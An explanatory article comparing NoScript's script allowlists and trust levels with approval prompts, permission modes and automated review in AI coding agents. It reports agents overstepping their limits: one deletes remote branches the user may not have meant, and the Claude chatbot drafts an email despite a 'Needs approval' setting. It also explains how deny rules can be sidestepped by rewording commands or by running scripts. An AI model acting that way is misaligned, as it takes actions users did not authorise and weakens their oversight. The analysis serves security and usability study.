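# NoScript's default-deny allowlists, permission fatigue and approval prompts in AI agents

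## Active content, default-deny rules and approval prompts

NoScript is a free browser extension that keeps web pages from running code until the user allows it. Someone who has just installed it and opens a newspaper's site may see a headline and some text, with blank space where the video, the comments and part of the layout should be. Clicking the NoScript icon lists the domains from which the page tries to load code. In an example from the how-to website Make Tech Easier, the New York Times site, nytimes.com itself starts out untrusted, and the reader can allow it until the browser closes or permanently. More of the page then works, but the list may grow, because the newly allowed scripts can load code from other sites. According to NoScript's *FAQ*, this is why users sometimes have to repeat the command that allows everything on a page.

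In Manual mode, Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can interrupt a developer in a similar way. Asked to fix a bug, it might read some files, propose a change and then stop before running the project's tests. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the screen shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, or refuse. In August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on most plans now begin in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

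NoScript and approval prompts in AI agents both require a person to decide before a program may do something. The decision protects that person only if they can tell a bad request from a good one and still make the effort after answering a great many.

### Active content and where it comes from

Active content is code or media that a web page runs in the browser, unlike text and images that it only displays. Most of it is JavaScript, which sites use for menus, forms, maps and video players. In *Guidelines on Active Content and Mobile Code*, draft guidance for US federal agencies, Jansen, Winograd and Scarfone (2008) use the term more broadly, for "electronic documents that can carry out or trigger actions automatically", which include PDF files and spreadsheets with macros. They are concerned that the person who opens the document does not knowingly start the action. They also warn that a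 web page looks like a brochure or a paper form, which people don't find threatening, and that this can give them a false sense of security about something that is in effect a program.

Much of this code does not come from the site the reader is visiting. Publishers load advertising, audience measurement, video players and payment systems from other companies' servers because that is quicker than building them. Some code comes from content delivery networks, which host libraries that many sites share. *Third Parties*, a chapter in the 2025 edition of the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web, found that at least nine in ten pages use at least one third party. The median page made 83 requests to third parties on a desktop computer, and the median among the thousand most popular sites was 129. A reader with NoScript faces far fewer decisions, since many requests fetch images and several often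 go to the same domain.

The publisher does not choose all of these parties directly, because one outside script often loads another. The median depth of such chains in the Web Almanac's data was three. A tag manager, for instance, mostly loads other scripts, which helps explain why the list on the newspaper's site can grow after the reader has allowed part of it. The survey also undercounts outside code, because some sites route it through an address of their own, where it looks like the publisher's. A reader who allows scripts by domain name would then let in both without knowing it.

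All of this code runs on the user's machine. Browsers confine it to a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and programs it can reach. An old FAQ on NoScript's website describes two remaining dangers. Code that stays in the sandbox can still steal what the user enters on the web, such as a card number, or impersonate the user in a financial transaction. Some attacks also exploit a flaw in the sandbox to gain wider access and install spyware.

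The FAQ's examples are Java and Flash, which browsers have since dropped, but sandbox escapes still happen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an attack that takes full control of iPhones and that several commercial surveillance vendors and suspected state-sponsored groups had used since at least November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *DarkSword*, the attack is written in JavaScript, and attackers delivered it through hidden frames in compromised Ukrainian websites. The attack began when the phone's browser loaded the frame.

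### Default-deny and the allowlist

Under a default-deny policy, software blocks everything that no rule permits. The allowlist is the list of sites, commands or tools that may run without further approval. An ordinary virus scanner does the opposite, blocking known threats and letting everything else through. Default-deny protects better against new attacks, because code that never runs cannot exploit a flaw, even one that nobody has discovered yet. But it also blocks harmless scripts that aren't on the allowlist, so somebody has to separate them from the harmful ones.

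Giorgio Maone, a software developer, first released NoScript in May 2005 and still maintains it; a new version came out on 23 November 2026. It works in Firefox, Chrome, Edge and several other browsers, and is built into the Tor Browser, which people use to stay anonymous online. Users can choose a more permissive setting at installation, but NoScript's *Usage* guide recommends "STRICT / Default Deny", which stops any site the user has not yet classified from running scripts.

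Users must decide which sites to trust, often with little more to go on than a domain name. In the old FAQ, Maone defines a trusted site as one whose owner is easy to identify and reach, so that there is someone to sue if things go wrong. Users can apply this test without reading code, and it is workable for a bank, but it is much less useful for the twelfth unfamiliar advertising domain on a news page.

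Maone also argues that an allowlist helps even when an attacker takes over an allowed site. He writes that in 99.9% of these cases the malicious script is hosted on another domain, which the user has probably not allowed, but he gives no data for the figure. The Ukrainian websites seem to fit his description, since investigators traced the hidden frames to a separate domain.

An allowlist records a user's judgement about a source, but what the source sends can change later. This happened with AppsFlyer, a company whose measurement script runs on many other firms' websites. VPNCentral's *AppsFlyer Web SDK compromise served crypto-stealing code in supply chain attack* reports that in March 2026, after a problem at the company's domain registrar, AppsFlyer's official domain began to serve altered code. The script's normal functions still worked, so nothing looked broken, and the websites that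 used it had changed nothing. Anyone who had permanently allowed the domain months earlier would have run the new code without being asked again. Feroot, a security vendor, notes more generally that a vendor's update or a hijacked delivery network can turn a clean script malicious.

### Agents, prompts and standing rules

An AI agent is a language model that chooses steps toward a user's goal and carries them out with software tools. A tool call is one operation that the agent requests, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The model produces the request, and a conventional program around it allows or blocks the operation. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, this program enforces the permission rules. Written instructions to the model influence what it attempts but not what the program allows.

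A permission prompt interrupts the user to ask whether to allow an action before it happens. Agents ask before only some actions. Claude Code lists and searches files without asking, even in Manual mode. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a sandbox in its usual setting, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the cases in which it must stop for approval, including edits outside the project folder and commands that need the network. Codex also has a network filter that closely resembles NoScript. When a user switches it on, commands can reach no outside address until the user adds a rule that allows one.

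These prompts guard against a somewhat different danger than a strange script poses. The user picked the agent and gave it the task, so the worry is less about who wrote the code than about overreach, meaning an action the user's task didn't authorise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are lines of development in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Outsiders can also cause trouble by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection.

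NoScript users decide whether to trust a domain, and that decision may hold for years. A developer supervising an agent has to judge whether each step belongs to the current task. The same deletion command can be right one day and disastrous the next, so the developer has to read the command and remember what they asked for.

The two also differ in what happens when the user does nothing. NoScript blocks scripts without interrupting the user, so someone who only wants the text can keep reading without ever deciding whether to allow them. An agent that asks for approval waits until the user answers, which makes the request hard to overlook but also gives the user a reason to answer quickly.

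An answer to a prompt can apply once or become a standing rule, which is a stored allow, ask or deny decision that applies to later cases. The scope of a permission is which actions it covers, on what, in which context and for how long. A NoScript user can allow a site until the browser closes, or let scripts from twitter.com run only on one particular blog. In Claude Code, choosing not to be asked again about `npm test` typically allows every command that starts with those words, in every later session in the same repository, but permission given at a prompt to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

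An allow rule can permit much more than it appears to. A rule for `git log` lets an agent view a project's history, while a rule for `git` followed by a wildcard covers every git command, including those that delete work. Anthropic notes that a rule allowing any command that begins with `python` is in practice close to allowing anything, because Python can run whatever program the agent writes. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file defines as the tests, and the agent may edit that file. As with AppsFlyer's domain, what a name refers to can change after the user has approved it.

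### The question and the four signs of decay

People answered security prompts in browsers, on phones and on desktop computers for many years before AI agents existed. Those prompts have lost protective value, and approval of agent actions may lose it in the same way. Anthropic's engineers think something similar does happen with agents. Their account of auto mode describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Permission fatigue is a broader term for any loss of care in permission decisions when there are many requests. It may come from habituation, in which a response to a stimulus weakens because the stimulus is repeated, or from shortcuts that people take on purpose.

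Approval would decay in the same way if people showed the following changes as their exposure to prompts grew:

1. They read less. They spend less time on each prompt, or look at fewer of its details, than they did at first.
2. They discriminate worse. Discrimination is how well a user separates requests that should be refused from those that should be accepted.
3. They grant wider permissions. They move from single approvals to standing rules, or from narrow rules to broad ones.
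4. They switch the system off, and let the script or the agent run without a check.

Permission fatigue is a decline in protection as a person sees more prompts. Someone who has never read the prompts is poorly protected from the start, so their protection hasn't declined. To show a decline, a study has to compare early decisions with late ones, or people who have seen few prompts with otherwise similar people who have seen many.

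Worse discrimination is the most direct of the four, because it means that more harmful requests get through. The others need more careful interpretation. A developer who has seen `npm test` two hundred times can recognise it at a glance, and reading it faster may do no harm. NoScript's allowlist is likewise designed to grow as the user adds familiar sites. According to an old guide on NoScript's site, the extension will learn from the user's habits and tend "to disappear in the background after a while". However, a user who habitually allows every source on every page loses the protection.

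Turning off approval prompts can also be reasonable. Anthropic's documentation advises users to skip permission prompts only inside an isolated environment where the agent can do no damage, so a developer who follows that advice is protected by isolation instead of prompts. Automated review, in which a model decides in place of the user whether an action may proceed, is a separate case because it removes the user's approval but keeps a check in place.

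A high approval rate is not by itself one of these signs. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it says suggests that many of them click by reflex. It also acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of those too.

The evidence comes from psychological theory, laboratory experiments, field and usage records, surveys and incident reports. Some of it is about older prompts and some is about agents. Experimenters can plant a dangerous request and count who refuses it, but participants usually have nothing of their own at stake. Usage records capture large numbers of real decisions but seldom show which were mistakes.

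## How NoScript grants and withholds permission

NoScript allows or blocks most scripts according to a stored list of rules, without asking the user, who steps in when a page doesn't work. Suppose a user opens an online shop for the first time. The page runs its own scripts from shop.example. It also uses code libraries from a content delivery network (cdn.example), a card form from a payment provider (pay.example), a visitor counter from an analytics service (stats.example) and banners from an advertiser (ads.example).

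### From page load to decision

The browser fetches the shop's page and begins to request everything the page refers to. NoScript identifies each source by its domain, notes the top-level site (the one in the address bar), and then looks up the source's trust level. A source without a rule gets the DEFAULT level, and on this first visit none of the five sources has a rule.

A trust level is a set of capabilities, which are things that content from a source may do. The `script` capability lets it run JavaScript, `media` lets it play sound and video, `frame` lets it appear as a page within the page, and `fetch` lets it request more data in the background. NoScript's manual lists about a dozen. According to Mozilla's *NoScript Security Suite version history*, Maone added one in October 2025 for WebAssembly, a compact format for fast programs in the browser. NoScript permits or blocks each capability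 separately, so the advertiser's frame can appear on the page while its script is blocked.

With every source at DEFAULT, the reader might see product names, prices and pictures, but the basket button does nothing. The NoScript icon in the toolbar shows that the extension has blocked something. NoScript's older manual describes different icons for a page with no scripts running, a page where the main site is allowed to run them but some other sources are not, and a page with everything allowed. Pointing at the icon showed the number of script tags on the page, and a count of zero meant the user probably had nothing to allow.

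Clicking the icon opens the list of sources. When the reader allows shop.example, NoScript reloads the page so that the shop's scripts can run from the start. One of them may then request the card form from pay.example, which appears in the list for the first time. Reloading can be a nuisance, especially for someone halfway through filling in a form. Older versions had an option to turn off automatic reloading, and the current version has had one since January 2026.

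### The trust levels

DEFAULT withholds scripts and other capabilities that could do harm, but allows some others. Maone still adjusts it. In April 2026, at the suggestion of the consultancy Security Research Labs, he removed `fetch` from the capabilities DEFAULT allows, except for users who had added `script` to that level.

Temp. TRUSTED turns on scripts and the other capabilities until the user closes the browser or presses a button that revokes all temporary permissions. Maone recommends it for sites that someone needs now but is unlikely to visit every day. Since October 2025, NoScript on Android has also erased these permissions when the last tab closes. The time limit doesn't restrict what a script can do before the permission ends. Palant (2007), in *Usability vs security*, described how an attacker could build a page that only looks broken so that visitors allow its scripts to fix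 it, an attack that would need only one visit.

TRUSTED grants the same capabilities and lasts after the browser restarts. Maone advises users to keep it for sites they really trust and use often. It isn't available in private windows or the Tor Browser, where, according to NoScript's current FAQ, the extension keeps the user's choices about sites only in memory and forgets them when the browser closes. This protects the user's privacy, since a saved allowlist is a partial record of the sites they have visited, but they have to make the same decisions again in the next session.

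UNTRUSTED blocks every capability, including plain frames and the fallback content that some pages provide for browsers without scripts. The older manual recommends it for advertisers that keep appearing in the menu, so that NoScript stops offering to allow them. This spares the user repeated decisions without letting any of their code run.

CUSTOM lets the user switch capabilities on and off one at a time, permanently or until the browser closes. The panel marks a capability in red if the site has tried to use it and NoScript has blocked it. CUSTOM gives the user the most control, but the user needs to know roughly what capabilities such as `fetch` and `webgl` do.

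### What a rule covers

A rule usually covers more addresses than the one the user is visiting. In the older manual's example, a user who allows mozilla.org also allows addons.mozilla.org and every other subdomain, over both encrypted and unencrypted connections. Users could choose an exact address instead. The rewritten versions from 2017 onwards have a padlock symbol that limits a rule to encrypted connections, as Dedoimedo's *Firefox 57 & Noscript 10 usage guide* explains. NoScript identifies sites by domain name, so someone who controls the network can impersonate an unencrypted site on the allowlist and get its permissions.

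A rule also applies on every site where the source appears. If a user sets pay.example to TRUSTED while buying something at one shop, its scripts are allowed to run on other shops' pages too. Simply Secure's *NoScript case study* found that few novices could explain this.

Contextual policies are the exception, because they allow a source only under a particular top-level site. To restrict the payment provider to the shop, the reader opens the list on the shop's page and sets pay.example to CUSTOM. A menu appears that reads "ANY SITE", and the reader makes sure scripts are off for that setting. They then choose the shop from the menu and switch on the capabilities marked in red, perhaps `script`, `frame` and `fetch`. Older versions required more expertise. One user needed akamai.net, a large delivery network, but didn't want to allow it everywhere. They had to write a rule in a small firewall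 language, for which NoScript's old FAQ supplied a template.

When a user clicks the placeholder for a blocked video or similar object, NoScript by default grants permission only temporarily and only on the current site. Maone introduced this default in April 2025.

### The shop page, source by source

A careful reader might choose a different level for each of the five sources:

| Source and choice | On the shop's page | On other sites | After a restart |
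|---|---|---|---|
| shop.example, Temp. TRUSTED | Menus and basket work | Its scripts may run wherever an allowed page includes them | Returns to DEFAULT |
| cdn.example, TRUSTED | Code libraries load | They load on every allowed page that uses them | No change |
| pay.example, CUSTOM, under shop.example only | Card form works | Scripts stay off | No change, unless the reader made the rule temporary |
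| stats.example, left at DEFAULT | Scripts stay off | Scripts stay off | No change |
| ads.example, UNTRUSTED | Scripts and frames stay off | Scripts and frames stay off | No change |

When the reader comes back a week later, only shop.example needs another click. The permanent permission for cdn.example is broad, but according to the old FAQ, a page can't load outside scripts, even from an allowed source such as cdn.example, until the user allows the page's own site.

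Blocking scripts from stats.example keeps out the analytics company's code but may not stop the company from counting the visit. A member of NoScript's support team made this point to a forum user called Beaver in *google.com whitelisted and potential protection bypass*. Tracking companies usually have a method that needs no script, such as an invisible image one pixel wide. The support team regards NoScript as a security tool and its privacy benefits as side effects.

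The rule for pay.example works as long as the card form is embedded in the shop's page. Some shops instead send the customer to the payment provider's website. The top-level site is then pay.example, so the contextual rule doesn't apply and NoScript blocks the scripts in the middle of a payment.

### Controls that save decisions

At installation, NoScript offers three settings for sites the user has not classified. In November 2025, Maone added this choice and a welcome page explaining it, although older versions had similar options deeper in the settings. Under Strict, all of the shop's scripts stay blocked until the user allows them. Under Easier, NoScript automatically sets the top-level site to Temp. TRUSTED, so the shop's own scripts run and the user decides only about the other four sources. Under Easiest, those sources also get the top-level site's permissions, except any that the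 user has set to UNTRUSTED or CUSTOM.

The Easier setting doesn't protect against a malicious site, such as one opened from a link in a fraudulent email. It still helps when attackers take over an honest site and load their code from elsewhere. The hidden frames on the compromised Ukrainian websites came from a separate domain, so Easier would have blocked their scripts. Easiest would have let them run because it works as a blocklist, stopping only sources the user has already restricted.

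A user who keeps the Strict setting can still allow every source in the list with one click on "Set all on this page to Temporarily TRUSTED". The command covers only the sources that NoScript has found so far, so in principle the user can look through them first. In the shop, it allows the analytics service and the advertiser along with the card form. Because these are normal temporary permissions, the advertiser's scripts can also run on other allowed pages until the browser closes. Older versions also had a command that made all of a page's temporary permissions permanent.

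The button that disables restrictions for a tab applies to every site that loads there, until the tab closes. Maone's example is a card payment that passes through several companies' websites and must not fail halfway. The contextual rule for pay.example did not cover this case. With the button, any site that the payment passes through can run scripts, including ones the user has never heard of. But it leaves no permissions behind for other tabs, so for a single purchase it can grant less access than allowing everything on the page.

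The button that disables restrictions globally turns off script blocking on all sites until the user turns it back on. The manual labels the button "dangerous" and tells users not to press it, and the November 2025 release gave it what the release notes call "scary styling". In Firefox, NoScript's filter against cross-site scripting still works when restrictions are disabled. The filter doesn't work in Chrome or related browsers, so pressing the button there leaves users little protection from NoScript.

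The older manual says NoScript will recede into the background, but how far it does depends on which permissions the user grants. Someone who permanently allows the sites they use every week will soon see few broken pages among them, while a cautious user who grants only temporary permissions starts again whenever the browser restarts. Script blocking responds to any source that isn't on the allowlist, whether or not it is malicious. It won't respond to an attack from an allowed source, although the manual says NoScript will come back promptly if the user stumbles on a malicious page.

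### Trust in domains and the 2015 dispute

NoScript grants trust by domain, but a trusted domain may later serve different content, as AppsFlyer's did in March 2026. Domains also expire and change owners, and a large one may host files from thousands of unrelated people. In June 2015, two security researchers showed that NoScript's default allowlist had such problems.

At that time, every new installation came with a list of trusted sites. The old FAQ lists PayPal, YouTube, Netflix, the webmail services of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, and several networks that host common code libraries. Maone called the list "very short" and suggested that security-minded users build their own. Support team members explained that Google was included partly so that new users could write to Maone for help through Gmail. Each entry was a standing rule that the user had not made. Attackers could also read the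 list in advance, and Palant (2007) had criticised it years earlier in *Predictable whitelists strike again*.

One of the researchers, Matthew Bryant, checked every domain on the list and found one that nobody owned. He bought it for less than eleven dollars and put a harmless test script there, which NoScript allowed to run, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers point out the holes in NoScript’s default whitelist*. *NoScript Bypass* (Bryant, 2015) describes the domain as expired, but in a thread on NoScript's forum, *JavaScript CDNs to add to whitelist*, a user had asked Maone to add several library hosts and apparently misspelt this one, which Maone added as written. Bryant reported the problem on 17 June, and Maone released a correction two days later.

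After reading about Bryant's discovery, Linus Särud also examined the list. Detectify's *Using Google Cloud to bypass NoScript* (2015) explains that an entry for one of Google's domains covered all of its subdomains, including one for a storage service where any customer could upload files. A stranger could therefore upload a script there, and NoScript would allow it to run. Maone fixed this within hours by narrowing the entry to the subdomain that hosts code libraries.

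Both researchers thought the problem went beyond these two entries. NoScript still extended trust to subdomains, any of which could be forgotten or badly secured. Bryant argued that users were relying on the listed sites to be secure as well as honest. This is a stricter test than Maone's, under which a user considers whether they could sue the site's owner, because a company that is easy to sue can still run an insecure subdomain.

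Maone left the treatment of subdomains unchanged but continued to trim the list. Version 2.7 removed three of his own websites to give attackers fewer openings, according to Debian's *stable upstream changelog*. In the forum thread *Update to NS 2.6.9.28rc2 deleted entries from my whitelist*, he wrote that users could refuse additions to their existing lists but would still receive removals, since those usually had a security reason. The setting for this didn't work at the time, and he was fixing it. Some earlier updates had added domains to existing lists so that a service would keep working after its owner moved files to a new address. When Maone added the library hosts to some existing users' lists, one of them objected to changes behind users' backs, and he reversed the change for people who had edited their lists.

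That October, Beaver asked whether trusting all of google.com carried the same risk. The support team replied that it knew of no google.com subdomain where strangers could upload files, and that it would reconsider if one appeared. A member who posts as Thrawn argued that a somewhat permissive list would protect more people by keeping them from leaving, since many reviewers complained that NoScript broke websites and said they wouldn't use it. Thrawn had no figures for how many would leave. Brinkmann (2015), in *NoScript Tip*, instead recommended clearing the list and rebuilding it while browsing. This removes trust the user never chose to give, but it breaks more pages and requires more decisions in the first weeks. Brinkmann added in 2018 that the rewritten NoScript also came with a list, whose entries users could reset to DEFAULT but not delete.

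### Warnings that interrupt

NoScript mostly relies on the user to decide which scripts can run, but its protection against cross-site scripting is automatic. In this kind of attack, one site sends a request that plants code in a page on another site, where the code runs as if the second site had written it. If the second site is on the allowlist, the list doesn't block the planted code. NoScript therefore checks requests between sites for text that looks like code.

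Older versions of NoScript removed the dangerous part of a suspicious request, then displayed a yellow bar to report it. A user could ignore the bar and remain protected, or choose "Unsafe Reload" to send the original request. The current version opens a dialog where the user chooses whether to block or allow the request, temporarily or permanently. Users must now interrupt another task to make a decision the software used to make, much as developers must when an AI agent asks for approval.

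This decision is also harder than deciding whether to trust a shop. The dialog concerns a single request between two sites, and the suspicious text may be harmless. Maone acknowledges in the older manual that the filter sometimes mistakes legitimate requests for attacks. The old FAQ cites eBay's advanced search, whose addresses can happen to be valid JavaScript. A March 2026 release fixed a fault that was causing false alarms. A permanent exception spares the user further warnings about a site like eBay, but it also removes the check on any real attack that later takes the same route.

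NoScript has one other warning of this sort, against a technique that lets a website identify an anonymous visitor. The check for this technique is on by default in private windows. NoScript usually removes the user's login details from the request, but in rare cases it stops the page from loading and prompts the user to choose whether to continue anonymously or normally. Neither warning appears in Chrome, Edge and related browsers, because they don't give extensions the access that the two checks need.

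## How AI agents ask before they act

NoScript's rules apply to sources of code, while an AI agent's rules apply to its actions. Suppose a developer uses Claude Code in Manual mode and has set three rules. One allows `npm test`, another requires the agent to ask before any `git commit` (which records a change in the project's history), and the last denies any `git push` (which sends recorded changes to a server). The developer asks the agent to fix a bug in how the program handles dates.

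### From request to action

After the developer approves the agent's edit to a file, the agent requests another tool call. The request names the tool that runs shell commands and contains the command `git status && npm test`. Before running anything, Claude Code passes the request to any hooks, which are checks that the developer or their organisation has programmed. A hook can refuse a tool call, but Anthropic explains that the deny and ask rules still apply if a hook approves one.

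The `&&` joins two commands, and Claude Code checks each separately. `git status` only displays information, so it is on a built-in list of commands that run without a prompt. The developer's rule allows `npm test`, so both commands run. If the agent had added a third command that deleted a folder, the rule would not have covered it, and the developer would have seen a prompt.

Claude Code checks each request against the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. According to Anthropic, a more specific rule doesn't take priority. A company that denies every command beginning with `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, can't use an allow rule to make an exception for `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files.

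In the example, the tests pass and the agent requests `git commit`. The ask rule matches, so the developer gets a prompt. When the agent requests `git push`, the deny rule blocks it without a prompt. The agent then requests `python3 setup.py`, which runs a script that came with the project. No rule matches, so the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, the developer gets a prompt.

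These rules match the text of a command, and an agent can write the same operation in several ways. `git -C . push` also pushes, but it doesn't begin with `git push`, so the deny rule misses it. In Manual mode the developer would still get a prompt, because no rule allows the command. Anthropic warns that such a deny rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the agent writes a command.

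### What the prompt shows and how long an answer lasts

Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` gives the developer options to approve once, stop being asked, refuse, or approve the command and switch the session to auto mode. The last option permits far more than that one command, so a developer who is tired of prompts can end most of them while answering one.

The developer can attach a comment to a single approval or refusal. If they refuse with a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and continues working, but without one it usually stops and waits for instructions.

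Claude Code offers to stop asking only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. If the developer accepts for several joined commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five at a time.

OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, which documents the source code of several coding agents, describes similar choices in Codex. When Codex asks to run a command, it shows the command's text, sometimes with a reason. It may also offer to stop asking about commands that begin the same way, and if the user accepts, it saves that choice permanently. When a command tries to reach a blocked internet address, the user can allow the address once or for the session. The user can also approve changes to particular files for the session.

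The same word in an approval prompt can mean different things in different agents. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, "Allow always" lasts only until the program restarts, but it also applies to requests that are already waiting, so one answer can approve several actions the user hasn't looked at. In Aider, another open-source agent, pressing Enter without typing anything usually counts as yes.

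### Permission modes and the defaults of late 2026

When no rule settles a request, the permission mode does. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code:

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and read-only commands | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, within the project folder | The user decides |
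| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that a second model approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, and most edits within the project folder | A second model allows or blocks them |
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions that the user has allowed in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few still cause a prompt, such as those that match an ask rule |

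In accept-edits mode, the common file commands that run without a prompt include `rm`, which deletes files. In plan mode, the user can approve a plan and let the agent carry it out in auto mode, so one approval may cover an hour of work.

In March 2026, Anthropic described manual approval as Claude Code's default. It made auto mode the default on most plans in August, and by late November had extended this to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Sessions still start in Manual mode for some organisations, including those that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans, which brings it to people who don't write code.

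Auto mode still checks the user's rules first, so the developer's ask rule for `git commit` would produce a prompt there too. The second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews most of the actions that no rule settles. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to live systems. It also blocks pushes if the user writes "don't push", although this instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Permission has to be more precise. Writing "you can force-push" allows a force push, which overwrites the history on the server, only if the user also names the branch.

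In auto mode, Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. These prompts tend to come after something has gone wrong or the classifier has made an error.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. In its usual setting, `npm test` and `python3 setup.py` would both run without a prompt unless they needed network access or needed to change files outside the project folder. OpenAI explains that users can write rules to allow, prompt for or forbid particular commands outside the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retired a stricter policy called `untrusted`. Developers who relied on it to review actions inside the sandbox now have to write their own rules, such as one that triggers a prompt before every `git commit`.

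Codex also offers automated review, but it was not the default in the documentation available in September. OpenAI recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users of the ChatGPT desktop app had to enable the other modes in the settings before selecting them. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is a separate Codex agent that handles only requests that would otherwise go to the user, and turning it on doesn't widen the sandbox. OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent is trained to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle.

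Other products are also adding automated review. On 10 November, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) announced it for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In a sample week of interactive command-line sessions, Kiro had asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls. With the new setting, a model approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user.

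### Opaque commands and over-wide rules

A developer asked to approve `python3 setup.py` can't tell what will happen by reading the command, because it runs a file that can contain any program. By convention, `setup.py` installs a Python package, but it might also download other software, delete files or send data to a stranger. A developer who approves the command approves whatever the file does, and won't know what that is unless they open the file.

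A script can also do things that the developer's rules forbid. Many projects keep passwords in a file called `.env`, and a deny rule for that file stops Claude Code from reading it with its file tools or with simple commands such as `cat .env`. But Anthropic cautions that the rule doesn't apply to a Python script that opens the file itself, so a developer who has set the rule could still expose the passwords by approving such a script.

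Even a command that involves no script may not show what it will affect. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"` deletes whichever folder's path was stored earlier in the variable `DIR`. In auto mode, the classifier blocks such a command if it can't find where the variable was set, and the agent can try again with the full path. In Manual mode, the developer has to notice that the path is missing and ask for it.

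A wildcard rule for Python makes this problem much worse because it allows almost anything. Rules for tools that start other programs are just as risky. A wildcard rule for `devbox run` is meant for work inside a prepared environment, but it also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which tries to delete the current folder.

A rule for `black src/` is far narrower. Black is a program that tidies the layout of Python code, and `src` is the folder to tidy. The rule has no wildcard, so it matches only this command. Even if the agent ran it a hundred times, the worst likely result would be an unwanted change in layout, which the developer can see and reverse. This assumes that `black` is the real formatter and not another program with the same name.

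When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends wildcard rules for interpreters such as Python and rules for package managers' run commands. It restores them when the session leaves auto mode, so they still apply in Manual mode. OpenAI also advises against a rule for every command that begins with `python`, and suggests precise rules such as `pnpm run lint`, which checks code for common mistakes. That rule is narrower, but the command, like `npm test`, runs whatever the project's configuration specifies.

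### Two extremes in commercial agents

Many researchers have proposed better ways for users to control agents. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems, most of them from academic papers, and compared them with five commercial agents. They started with 30 proposals and dropped nine. One reason for dropping a proposal was that it applied the same policy to every user.

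The proposals mostly try to reduce the user's work. Six let people write a policy in ordinary language, five predict what the user would want from the task or other context, and one more predicts it from the user's earlier decisions. Only three ask the user to decide while the agent is working. Michael and Roesner found no system that demands little effort from the user, states its policies with formal precision and enforces them with predictable software. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, though the commercial agents usually do.

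The five commercial agents were the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (which works with files on the user's computer), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (which controls a remote browser) and Codex. Between late May and early June 2026, the researchers set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account. They looked through its permission settings and, if it had any, granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They then gave the agent tasks that needed those permissions, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks in a new session for each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

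Michael and Roesner concluded that the products tend toward two extremes. Some keep the user in control but require answers to frequent prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, required approval for every action that fell under a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. Others show few prompts and give the user little insight into or control over what the agent may do. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking.

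The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". "Needs approval" was selected, but Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed `approvalRequired: false`. When researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

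They interpret this as a hidden automated review that users can turn off only by blocking or disconnecting the tool. The log shows that the product skipped the approval, but not how it reached that decision. Claude's explanation is weak evidence, because a model may lack information about why the software around it did something. Whether or not there was a hidden review, the user didn't get the prompt that the setting was supposed to produce.

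Users of Claude Cowork were told that permission to delete files would end with the task, but the session kept the permission and could use it again when someone reopened it. Codex's automated review was more transparent. It had a visible setting and was off by default, but once turned on, it applied to every tool in the session.

The walkthroughs covered fast-changing products from only two companies, and Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect the products' internal workings. Their two extremes also leave out some of what Claude Code and Codex now offer. Users of both can write rules for individual commands, and OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy. In Claude Code's auto mode, users can print the classifier's rules and see a list of recently blocked actions. But these controls mainly help people willing to read documentation and edit rules.

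### How agent approvals differ from NoScript decisions

The two systems ask people for different kinds of decisions:

| | NoScript | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the decision? | Usually the user, after noticing that a page doesn't work | The agent, when it requests an action that needs approval |
| What is the unit of permission? | A source of code, sometimes on one site only | An action, a group of commands, a folder, an internet address or a whole plan |
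| Does the same item recur? | Often, because many sites use the same sources | Test commands do, but many requests are new, and a familiar command can have a new effect |
| What does a wrong refusal cost? | Part of a page doesn't work until the user allows the source | The task stops, or the agent spends time on another approach |
| What does a wrong approval cost? | A script may steal what the user enters or exploit a flaw in the browser | The agent may delete files, leak data or damage systems that other people use |
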